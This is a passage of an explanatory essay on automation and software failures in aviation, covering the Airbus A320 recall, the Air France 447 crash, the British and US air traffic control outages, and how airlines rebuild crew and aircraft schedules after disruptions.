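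The European regulator EASA ordered airlines on 28 November to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next passenger flight. The order led to the largest recall in Airbus's history, covering about 6,000 jets, or half the A320 family. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* describes the repair, in which an engineer carried a data loader into the cockpit, connected it by cable and loaded the earlier software. Airbus first estimated that this would take three hours per aircraft. American Airlines said many of its jets would need about two, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*.

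It was also hard to identify the affected aircraft, because the first alert did not list serial numbers and Airbus had no up-to-date record of which jet ran which version. At least one large airline did not have enough data loaders. Some older jets needed a new computer, though fewer than the 1,000 first estimated. The work still went faster than expected, and fewer than 100 aircraft were waiting by Monday 1 December, according to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*. JetBlue planned to cancel about 20 flights that day, and Avianca kept new bookings closed until 8 December. In the United States the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that only about 550 might need work.

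Regulators and investigators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report in January 2026 called the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor", and the inquiry was still open in May, according to Daniels. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, applies the same phrase to a malfunction of the computer. The directive keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install approved later versions.

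The 6,000 jets shared a weakness, but radiation would have triggered it in one computer at a time, so they were unlikely to pitch down together. The order to stop flying until repaired, however, applied to all of them at once. That was tolerable because a parked aircraft, unlike a switched-off grid, does little harm, and because Airbus had an older version of the software that it trusted.

### The update that airlines refused

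In September 2026 a fault became known in new software for the 737 MAX's flight management system, which plans the route and guides the autopilot. When a pilot broke off a landing, the fault could force the autopilot into a simpler mode for controlling the aircraft's pitch, giving the crew more work at a busy moment. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, delayed approval of the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft (Pope, 2026, *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software*).

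On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault "is not a safety concern". Bloomberg's *Boeing 737 Max Glitch Found Not to Be Safety Issue by FAA* (2026) reports the board's reasons: pilots keep full control, and the cockpit displays show clearly what has happened. Neither was true of MCAS, so the decision seems reasonable. US airlines had meanwhile avoided the fault by not installing the update. Ostrower's *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (2026) describes it as one of many bugs that put them off, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing went back to older software on new aircraft.

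### Bainbridge's ironies

The review board's reasoning depends on the pilot being ready to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people less ready to do so. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

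Both jobs are harder than they look. People are bad at watching a display that rarely changes, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention declines within about half an hour. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. A recent FAA order on about 300 older 737s addresses a similar problem. According to UA.News' *FAA mandates inspections of certain next-generation Boeing 737s* (2026), bad data can disable the monitor that should disconnect the automatic throttle when the two engines' thrust differs too much. The aircraft may then roll unexpectedly, and a crew that doesn't notice in time could lose control.

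Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When operators have to take over, something unusual has typically gone wrong, so the task is harder than the routine work that was automated. They also lack the feel for the situation that they would have if they had been in control for the past hour. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system learned their skills by running it manually, and their successors won't have done so. She concluded that the best automated systems, which almost never need help, may need the most spending on training. The same would apply to the staff overseeing a single AI controller that had run well for years.

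Her remedies included regular manual work and simulator practice, though she pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen.

### Air France 447

The usual test case for this argument is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that their speed readings disagreed, switched off the autopilot and changed to alternate law, as designed. The BEA's final report (2012) found that the readings were wrong for less than a minute. In that time one of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

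Much of this matches Bainbridge's description. After hours of quiet monitoring, two pilots had to take over by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft is more sensitive, just as the automatic protection against stalling shut off. But the BEA found that neither had ever been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so the problem was a gap in training more than a loss of skill.

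The aircraft's design also made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice on earlier flights and landed safely, so a crash was not inevitable.

A French lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both in May 2026. Its presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain" behind the pilots' actions (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). Both companies have said they will appeal. An investigation mentioned in AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* found that Airbus had known of problems with this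 type of pitot tube since at least 2002.

To test which skills fade, Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most of the pilots' control skills were still good, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. The study is small, but it suggests that Bainbridge's worry applies more to understanding the situation than to handling the controls.

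### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying has become far safer as automation has spread, even if automation makes pilots worse at emergencies. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The airlines' trade body IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. Deaths were higher in 2025, when an Air India crash at Ahmedabad and a mid-air collision over Washington together killed 305 people on the two airliners.

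Automation does not explain all of the improvement in safety. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved over those decades, and investigators learned from each crash. Airbus's own accident statistics show fewer losses of control in fly-by-wire aircraft than in the previous generation of jets. This is better evidence that automation helped, because it compares aircraft flying in the same years, but fly-by-wire jets are newer on average and may belong to better-run airlines.

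The safety record and Bainbridge's argument are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that purely manual flying leads to ten crashes in some number of flights, and that automation prevents nine of them but causes one new crash when the pilots botch taking over from it. Crashes fall from ten to two, which makes flying five times safer, even though the share of crashes involving automation rises from zero to half. The record therefore supports automating an aircraft whose pilots can still fly it. It offers little evidence about removing the pilots, because airliners have always carried them and nobody systematically counts the flights on which they corrected the software.

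Airlines also spend heavily to keep that fallback usable. Their pilots return to the simulator regularly, often every six months. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let crews fly by hand more often, and later that year it required US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls.

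## Air traffic control: the British failure of 2023 and the US ground stop of 2026

Air traffic controllers also rely on parked aircraft doing little harm. When their computers fail, they slow or stop departures, so they only have to deal with the aircraft already in the air. How well this works depends on which computer has failed and how long controllers can manage without it.

### How controllers see and talk to aircraft

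A tower directs an airliner during take-off, an approach control facility guides it away from the airport, and a regional centre takes over at high altitude. The order reverses on the way down. The United States has 22 regional centres, according to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*. Each controller in a centre is responsible for one block of airspace and hands flights to the next controller.

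To do this, a controller needs flight plans, radar and radio. A flight plan lists the route as a series of waypoints, which are fixed positions with short codes. A computer uses the route and the aircraft's speed to work out when the flight will reach each block of airspace, and shows the flight's details to the controller there in advance.

Radar shows where the aircraft actually is. An antenna on the ground sends out a signal, and a transponder on board replies with an identifying code and the aircraft's altitude. A data line carries the reply to the centre, where a computer matches the code to the flight plan and puts the flight's name next to a dot on the screen.

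Controllers' radios work roughly by line of sight. An aircraft at 35,000 feet can receive a transmitter's signal from about 230 nautical miles away, but one at 5,000 feet only from about 90. A regional centre can cover several states, so it needs transmitters at many remote sites, and a data line carries the controller's voice to each of them. A fault in the ground network can therefore cut a controller off from a pilot even though both radios work.

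The American failure of 2026 was much more urgent than the British one of 2023 because it affected radar and radio, while the British one affected only flight plans. A centre that stops receiving new flight plans can work for hours from the ones it already has, but if its radar and radio become unreliable, controllers have to act within minutes.

### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, a program at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, received a valid flight plan for an airliner flying from Los Angeles to Paris. Within 20 seconds, both the program and its backup had stopped. NATS's incident report and the independent review that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned describe how this happened.

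Eurocontrol, the organisation that collects flight plans for Europe, sends each plan to NATS in two versions. One is the route as the airline filed it, which may leave out some of the points along the way. The other is an expanded list with those points filled in. NATS needs only the part of the route that crosses UK airspace, and its program looked for that part roughly as follows:

1. In the expanded list, find the point where the flight enters UK airspace and the point where it leaves.
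2. Find the entry point in the filed route.
3. Find the exit point in the filed route. If it isn't there, try the next point in the expanded list, and keep going until one matches.
4. Take the part of the filed route between the two matches and send it to the controllers' computers.

The third step is sensible, because airlines don't have to list the exact point where they leave a country's airspace. But it assumes that each code appears only once on a route. Here is a simplified version of what the program received, with letters in place of most of the real waypoints:

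- filed route: DVL, A, Paris
- expanded list: DVL, A, B, C, D, DVL, Paris

The flight enters UK airspace at A and leaves it at C. The program finds A in second place in the filed route. It then searches the filed route for C, then D, and finds neither. The next point in the expanded list is DVL, which stands for Deauville, in Normandy. The program finds DVL in first place in the filed route, where it stands for Devils Lake, in North Dakota.

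The program now placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace over North Dakota, hours before its entry. Because the exit came before the entry, the program couldn't extract the UK section of the route. The programmers hadn't provided for this case, so the program treated it as a critical error and shut down, a response meant to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, processed the same flight plan with the same code, and shut down as well.

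A very small change would have prevented this. If the program had searched for the exit only in the part of the route after the entry, it would have skipped Devils Lake and matched Paris. The aviation authorities knew that some waypoints shared a code, and their rule was to keep those waypoints far apart so that nobody would confuse them. That rule helps pilots, who know which continent they are over, but not a program that compares only the letters of the codes.

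NATS defended the decision to design the program to shut down, because a wrong route could have misled a controller about where an aircraft was going. That danger was real, but to avoid it the program needed only to reject one flight plan and pass it to a person. Instead it stopped processing all flight plans, which disrupted flights across Britain.

By then the program had processed about 15 million flight plans in roughly five years, far more than the 46,000 simulated emergencies that would establish a failure rate of one in 10,000 for a reactor's protection software. But at three million plans a year, a program that fails on one plan in 15 million will fail about once every five years. If every such failure stops the whole service, even a very low error rate per plan is too high. The backup didn't help because it shared the fault, which corresponds to a β of 100% in the beta-factor model.

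### Sixty plans an hour

Controllers noticed little at first, because NATS had about four hours of flight plans already loaded. After that, staff would have to type in new plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the several hundred the program handled. NATS therefore limited the number of flights before the stored plans ran out.

NATS had the same four hours to repair the system, and the independent review found that it used them badly. The engineers on site tried the usual restarts, which failed. A more senior engineer on call tried to help from home, but a full restart was possible only on site, and he took about an hour and a half to get there. He then had trouble logging in because the system couldn't readily verify his password in that state. NATS didn't ask the manufacturer, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis found the flight plan that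 had caused the problem in the program's detailed logs, and the system was back in service roughly six hours after it had stopped.

The review estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Nobody was hurt, and controllers could see every aircraft throughout.

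The manual fallback worked as NATS intended, but its capacity was far too small for normal traffic on a busy holiday. If 300 flights an hour were due to cross British airspace and staff could enter only 60 plans an hour, the queue would grow by 240 flights every hour. A fallback of this size can keep a few essential flights going while engineers repair the system.

### The flood from Arkansas

The US outage began in the network that carries radar and radio feeds, which the defence contractor L3Harris Technologies runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Older parts of the network use time-division multiplexing, in which each feed has its own regular time slot on the line. Newer networks split the feeds into packets that share the line. Telephone companies are withdrawing the old copper lines, so L3Harris is moving the sites to fibre. At some sites, it installs a device that translates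 between the two kinds of network, made by Juniper, a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

On 21 October 2026, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install one of these devices at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on Friday 13 November and had trouble again. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later explained the trouble to Congress, in testimony quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The new fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. That set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

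Officials described the technician as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done the same work many times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground*.

Trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Controllers at the Indianapolis centre first noticed it when they had difficulty talking to flight crews (Tom's Hardware, *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*). The FAA stopped traffic in Chicago, then announced a nationwide ground stop, which bars aircraft from taking off. The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) puts that announcement at 3:54 p.m. According to the FAA's account in MeriTalk, 17 of the 22 regional centres and several approach control facilities became unstable. Radar and radio cut out intermittently,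 at times on both the main and the backup lines.

Finding the source took hours. The flood was coming from both El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. L3Harris blocked both sites, and the network stabilized. The FAA also turned off broadcasting on the devices at the two sites and on about 60 similar devices elsewhere. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

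The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132 cancellations and about 7,030 delays, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA attributes 9,082 of its cancellations to major airlines, which is close to FlightAware's total, so the gap probably comes mostly from smaller operators that FlightAware didn't include. Neither figure measures the outage's effect exactly, because some of these flights would have been cancelled anyway, and airlines cancelled thousands more over the weekend.

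Earlier in the week of the outage, the FAA had announced that it would extend SMART, an AI tool that helps plan traffic, nationwide. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the outage was unrelated to SMART, and officials cited in NDTV Profit (2026) reported no evidence that AI was involved.

### Why one site could disturb 17 centres

The network received about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, and its older equipment became unstable under the load. Tom's Hardware points out that a modern network could handle hundreds of thousands.

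Broadcasting explains how so much traffic could come from so few devices. Most messages on a network go to one device, but a broadcast goes to every device that can receive it, which is useful when a new device needs to announce itself. If the network contains a loop and nothing discards the duplicates, the copies keep circulating. For example, if each device passes a broadcast on to two others, one message becomes two, then four, and after ten steps 1,024. The real network certainly had a different layout, but Duffy described the same kind of problem to senators as "a loop of data", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

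The same kind of overload probably locked up the two pump controllers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006. In both cases, having separate units helped little because they shared a network.

### Bad installation or incompatible routers

The companies and officials involved have given several explanations, and each of them has a reason to prefer its own.

Bedford blames bad installation and configuration. He also concedes a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements coincided, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. Duffy was harsher, telling senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, put it in the wrong place and failed to monitor the network adequately.

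L3Harris says it found an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre made worse. If that is right, the installation exposed a problem that years of testing had missed. The permanent fix would have to come from a router manufacturer, which L3Harris has asked to modify its software.

HPE says that its device did not fail and that nobody has asked it for new software. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, disputes that the device is a router. In an interview (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*), he calls it a simple bridge between old and new circuits. He says L3Harris had left on multicasting, a feature that sends one message to many receivers and that "was not necessary for this use case".

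The older routers came from Cisco, which wrote its own analysis of the failure. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco concluded that L3Harris had placed devices at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on, when devices set up that way belong at its centre. Cisco also said that L3Harris prolonged the outage by being slow to detect the problem. Cisco and Duffy both say that the two makes of equipment can work together if they are properly integrated.

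These accounts conflict less than the companies' statements suggest. None of the parties disputes that messages from the new devices overwhelmed older equipment. If Neri is right that the feature was unnecessary, L3Harris could have avoided the flood by switching it off, and "incompatible" mostly means that nobody had checked how the old routers would handle it. This favours the FAA's version. But HPE and Cisco have an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, and so does the FAA, which takes part in testing new equipment and is responsible for supervising L3Harris. The network also has a weakness regardless of who configured the device, because one remote radio site can disturb most of the country's control centres.

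The network's history makes it less convincing to treat the 2026 outage as one of Perrow's system accidents, in which small failures interact in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The three coinciding elements in Bedford's testimony (a faulty fibre line, a forced configuration and a backup line that carried the excess traffic onwards) do sound like such an accident, since each might have been harmless alone. But in November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor, Harris, disrupted the processing of flight plans and delayed more than 800 flights. The Wall Street Journal reports that an FAA inquiry into that outage found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed. Bloomberg's *L3Harris Finds Itself Back in the Spotlight After ATC Meltdown* reports that an FAA panel also criticised how Harris maintained and monitored the network. The exact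 sequence in 2026 may have been hard to predict, but the same network had already had an outage involving a new router, too much traffic and slow detection.

### The inspector general's inquiry

On 2 December 2026 Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's supervision of the company, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. In his memo, he listed concerns about testing before installation, the quality of the installation, and the monitoring of the network and response to the incident. He also raised the possibility that L3Harris had misrepresented what it had done.

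Duffy told senators that L3Harris would not hand over its network logs from the day of the outage. L3Harris disputes this, saying that the FAA has had full access and began reviewing the logs at the company's headquarters on 14 November. It also says it will cooperate with the inspector general. Duffy admitted that the FAA's own oversight had not been good enough and said the agency might hire another company, such as AT&T or Verizon, to help monitor the network.

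A 2024 audit by the inspector general found that the FAA had improperly approved ten extensions to this contract without competition, adding 57 months and about $1.5 billion to the original agreement, according to the Hindustan Times' *FAA outage puts decades of delayed air traffic upgrades under renewed scrutiny*. The inspector general had also concluded after the 2009 outage that the FAA did not supervise Harris adequately, so the new inquiry will examine a weakness that the FAA has known about for 17 years.

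### What 68 good installations prove

Officials have pointed out that the same kind of Juniper device had been installed in the network at least 68 times before without trouble. That record is weak evidence that the procedure was sound and the technician unlucky, as a calculation like the one for reactor software shows.

Suppose that each installation has a probability p of causing a flood. The chance that 68 in a row go well is

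(1 − p)⁶⁸.

If each installation had a 4.3% chance of going wrong, the chance that all 68 would go well would be about 5%. So 68 good installations would justify 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 23 would go wrong. L3Harris is expected to convert more than 3,600 routers to Juniper devices. Even if only one in 1,000 went wrong, three or four of those conversions would cause a flood like the one of 13 November if nobody found and removed the cause.

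The actual evidence is weaker still, because not all of the 68 installations were harmless. The device in Amarillo also began to send out floods of messages, about three weeks after it was installed. An installation can look successful because the conditions that will make it fail haven't occurred yet. L3Harris also told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers but that only 69 were in operation, so most could not yet have caused trouble.

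Duffy's remark that contractors had done this kind of work thousands of times has the same problem. Most of those jobs replaced copper with fibre under different conditions, with different equipment at each end. They show that technicians can usually connect a fibre line, but provide little evidence about how a particular device will behave when its main line is faulty, its backup is old copper and its broadcasting function is on.

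### Backups that shared the damage

Two earlier American outages show other ways for a backup to fail along with the main system.

On 11 January 2023, the FAA stopped domestic departures for a little under two hours because of a fault in the system that distributes Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs). Pilots check these notices before takeoff for hazards such as closed runways. The trouble had begun the previous afternoon, and the FAA ordered the stop while it restarted the system. FlightAware counted 10,563 delays and more than 1,300 cancellations (NBC Philadelphia, *Flight Disruptions Ease After FAA Outage, as Officials Vow to Investigate*).

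Contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database with its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*. An unnamed source told NBC that the damaged file had reached both systems. If so, the process meant to keep the backup ready also damaged it. A backup needs fresh data to be useful, but the connection that supplies the data can also carry errors. One partial remedy is to keep an additional copy that is a few hours old and disconnected from the live system. This copy will lack the latest warnings, which staff can add by hand, but errors introduced after it was made cannot reach it.

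The Dallas outage of September 2025 began when someone accidentally cut two fibre cables. Controllers at the approach facility for the city's two main airports lost radar and radio, and flights at both airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines' chief operating officer wrote that the cuts had hit both the primary and the secondary data paths, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas*. The FAA blamed the telephone company Frontier for multiple failures and L3Harris for not making sure that the redundant connections worked. The FAA had another way of releasing flights from their gates, but it was extremely slow.

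The two paths in Dallas may have looked independent on a diagram, but whether they were depends on details such as which trench a cable runs through, which often only the telephone company knows. The Dallas outage suggests that nobody was checking the FAA's data lines as strictly as US nuclear regulations require for a reactor's two grid circuits. The vulnerability remained a year later. In September 2026, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line, and the FAA suspended flights across the Northeast, according to FedScoop's *FAA blames telecommunications issue for nationwide ground stop*.

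In Britain the backup ran the same code as the main program. In the January 2023 failure the backup apparently received the same damaged file as the main system. In Dallas the spare path was cut or didn't work, and on 13 November 2026 a backup line carried the flood into the rest of the network. All four systems were designed with redundancy, but none had enough diversity. Switching off the main system to test the backup would probably have revealed only the weakness in Dallas. The other three backups could have passed that test on a normal day, because they failed only when the fault that stopped the main system also reached them.

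### What stopping departures achieved

None of these failures caused an aircraft to crash or collide, mainly because controllers could reduce the traffic. When the ground stop of November 2026 began, about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. With no new departures, that number fell with every landing, so the controllers' work became easier while the equipment was still broken.

The ground stop didn't directly help those 3,500 aircraft, which needed several other safeguards to keep working while they landed. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed up, and by Duffy's account in the Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*, controllers never lost radar or communications completely. Pilots who lose contact also have standard rules that generally keep them on the route the controller last approved, so controllers can predict where they will go. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system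 that communicates directly with the transponders of nearby aircraft. The flood couldn't affect this system because it doesn't use the ground network, which is the kind of diversity nuclear regulators ask for.

The outage is good evidence that a partial loss of radar and radio is survivable if departures stop quickly, but weaker evidence about a total loss. If 17 centres had lost all radar and radio, controllers could not have separated thousands of aircraft, and safety would have depended on the pilots' procedures and the collision-avoidance system. Those are designed for occasional use, and nobody has tested them on that scale.

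Ordering the stop was also easier than fixing the fault. Controllers in Indianapolis noticed a problem with their radios, and the FAA could order a nationwide stop without knowing the cause. Finding the cause required someone who could connect symptoms in 17 centres with a job at a small radio site in Arkansas, and the Wall Street Journal reports that an FAA employee helped make that connection only hours later. This is a mild form of Perrow's dilemma about authority. The central decision was quick because it was simple and cautious, but the diagnosis depended on detailed local knowledge that the people in charge didn't have.

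### Fifty billion dollars

The Trump administration has used the outage to argue for replacing the network faster. Congress provided $12.5 billion for modernising air traffic control in 2025. Shortly before the ground stop, the administration was asking for about $30 billion more, and afterwards it raised the request to $50 billion. Bedford told Congress that the FAA is behind schedule on the secure digital network that will replace the failing one and urgently needs money to catch up. The FAA is paying L3Harris about $1 billion a year to keep the old network running.

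Lawmakers of both parties doubted the figure. The two-page request divided the money into five areas of roughly $10 billion each. When Representative Jesús García asked why the request had grown by $20 billion in five days, Bedford replied that this was "above my pay grade", according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*. Some members also noted that the FAA had billions left from 2025. Bedford answered that about $9 billion of the $12.5 billion could be spent now and that the FAA had committed half of that.

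The outage supports replacing the old equipment, because a network that fails at 250 connection attempts a second has almost no margin for error. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the department, told CBS News that whatever caused the outage would probably not have happened if the FAA had finished its upgrades a decade ago. But the outage is little evidence of whether $50 billion is the right amount. According to the Los Angeles Times, only about $10 billion of the additional money would go to upgrading the system, and most of the rest would pay for buildings such as airport towers.

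Replacing the network also means thousands more jobs like the one in El Dorado, during which old and new equipment have to work side by side. The risk of another flood is therefore likely to be highest during the upgrade. Some precautions are cheap. L3Harris can switch off functions that a device doesn't need, test each new combination of equipment on a separate network, and stop work when something unusual happens on a line. The FAA has said it will reconsider when to schedule maintenance at remote sites. It has usually done this work during the day, but it does most maintenance at its major facilities at night, when far fewer aircraft are flying.

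## Airlines: why schedules collapse after the computers come back

When controllers let aircraft take off again, each airline still needs its own software to get its flights ready. A fault in one of these programs typically holds up departures for one to a few hours. Recovery takes much longer if aircraft and crews end up in the wrong cities, and longest if the airline no longer knows where its crews are.

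### What it takes to release one flight

Before an airliner leaves the gate, several programs have to do their part:

- Crew assignment finds pilots and flight attendants who are qualified, rested and in the right city.
- Flight planning chooses the route, calculates the fuel and files the plan with air traffic control.
- Maintenance records show whether mechanics have signed off the aircraft as fit to fly.
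- Passenger systems handle bookings and check-in, and count the people and bags on board.
- Weight and balance software combines those counts with the fuel and cargo to work out how heavy the aircraft is and where its centre of gravity lies. Pilots need this to set the right speeds for take-off.

A flight can't leave if any of these is missing. In August 2025 United Airlines held its aircraft at major US airports for hours because of a fault in Unimatic, a system that stores flight information and passes it to other programs, including the one for weight and balance. The Associated Press reported that this delayed more than 1,000 flights. On 16 November 2026 United held departures again for about an hour and 40 minutes. Pilots told controllers that the problem was in a system that helps them determine the aircraft's final weight, but United didn't say whether Unimatic had failed again.

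American Airlines had a similar outage on 28 July 2026. ABC News' *American Airlines flights resume after brief IT outage* (2026) reports that the airline stopped its departures nationwide after what it called a brief connectivity problem. Flights were leaving again that evening.

Pilots used to calculate a plane's weight with pencil and paper, then radio in the result. United waited for the computer instead, which was sensible because a wrong weight can be dangerous at take-off.

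### Three aircraft and three crews

An aircraft can fly more hours a day than a crew can legally work, so crews often change aircraft. A late arrival can therefore leave one later flight without an aircraft and another without a crew.

Suppose three flights are due to land in New York at noon. Aircraft 1 is carrying crew A, aircraft 2 crew B and aircraft 3 crew C. At 1 p.m. the same aircraft and crews are due to leave again in different pairs, as the table below shows. Aircraft and crews both need an hour between flights. All three crews started at 7 a.m. and, to keep the example simple, may work for 12 hours, so they have to land by 7 p.m. New York time.

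Aircraft 1 and crew A arrive three hours late, at 3 p.m. If staff wait for them, the Denver flight can't leave until 4 p.m. and would land at 8 p.m., after crew B's limit, so the airline would have to cancel it. The Atlanta flight, which needs crew A, would leave three hours late. But crew B and aircraft 3 are both free in New York at 1 p.m., and staff can send them to Denver together.

| Flight due out at 1 p.m. | Flying time | Original plan | If staff wait | If staff swap |
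|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 4 hours | Aircraft 1, crew B | Cancelled | On time with aircraft 3, crew B |
| Chicago | 2½ hours | Aircraft 2, crew C | On time | On time |
| Atlanta | 2½ hours | Aircraft 3, crew A | 3 hours late | 3 hours late with aircraft 1, crew A |

The swap saves the Denver flight, but it leaves aircraft 3 in Denver overnight. If mechanics in Atlanta were due to work on it that evening, staff need another solution. *Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the other usual options. An airline can call in reserve crews, fly a crew as passengers to where they are needed (deadheading), or fly an empty aircraft to another city (ferrying). Ferrying is expensive, so airlines do it sparingly.

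A person can solve this example on paper, because six ways to assign the aircraft and six ways to assign the crews make only 36 combinations. With ten flights there are about 13 trillion, and a large airline operates thousands of flights a day, each of which it could also delay or cancel.

Software can search such a problem without checking every combination. Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, describe a system that does this with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for problems with many yes-or-no choices. In simplified form, each possible assignment is one such choice and has a cost, as does each cancellation. The program looks for the cheapest set of choices that meets these conditions:

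- Every flight has an aircraft and a crew, or the airline cancels it.
- No crew exceeds its legal limits.
- Every aircraft reaches its maintenance appointment.
- An aircraft or crew can leave only from a city where it already is.

The last condition is the weak point, because the program has to start from where everyone actually is. Suppose crew B replaced another crew at the last minute and nobody recorded the change, so the computer still lists crew B in Miami. The program then has only two crews for three flights and cancels one of them, even though crew B is at the gate beside a working aircraft, and a faster program would make the same mistake.

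### Southwest, December 2022

Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews on a very large scale after Winter Storm Elliott. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), it cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. (The department's formal *Consent Order* (2023) gives the same number for flights that Southwest "cancelled or significantly delayed" between 21 December and 2 January, so the number of cancellations alone may be a little lower.)

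In his US Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer Andrew Watterson (2023) described how a weather problem became a crew problem within three days. The storm nearly closed Southwest's two largest stations, Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews begin and end their work. Crews generally work in three-day trips, so a crew that can't start its trip leaves up to three days of flights without a crew. As the storm moved east, coordination between headquarters and the airports got worse, and Southwest began to cancel flights shortly before departure instead of in batches well ahead.

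Each late cancellation changed crew schedules, and the schedulers couldn't record the changes as fast as they came in. Watterson said the crew software never stopped running, but it couldn't reassign crews without up-to-date schedules. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* explains that the software was good at planning future changes but had no way to record past ones, so once the schedulers fell behind, they couldn't catch up. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, described this as "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

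Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that Southwest used two separate programs. One, nicknamed the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, SkySolver, rearranged the crews. During the storm, the Baker produced plans without enough available crews to fly them. Schedulers had to find out by telephone where crews were, and crews spent hours on hold trying to reach schedulers. By Murray's count, Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, some on routes where it had cancelled the passenger flight. Each day, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots travelled as passengers.

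On 26 December Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. This helped the schedulers as a ground stop helps controllers, because fewer new changes came in while they worked through the old ones. Watterson said the airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. But Murray said the cuts caused more mismatches between crews and aircraft, and that most of the cancelled flights had two pilots assigned.

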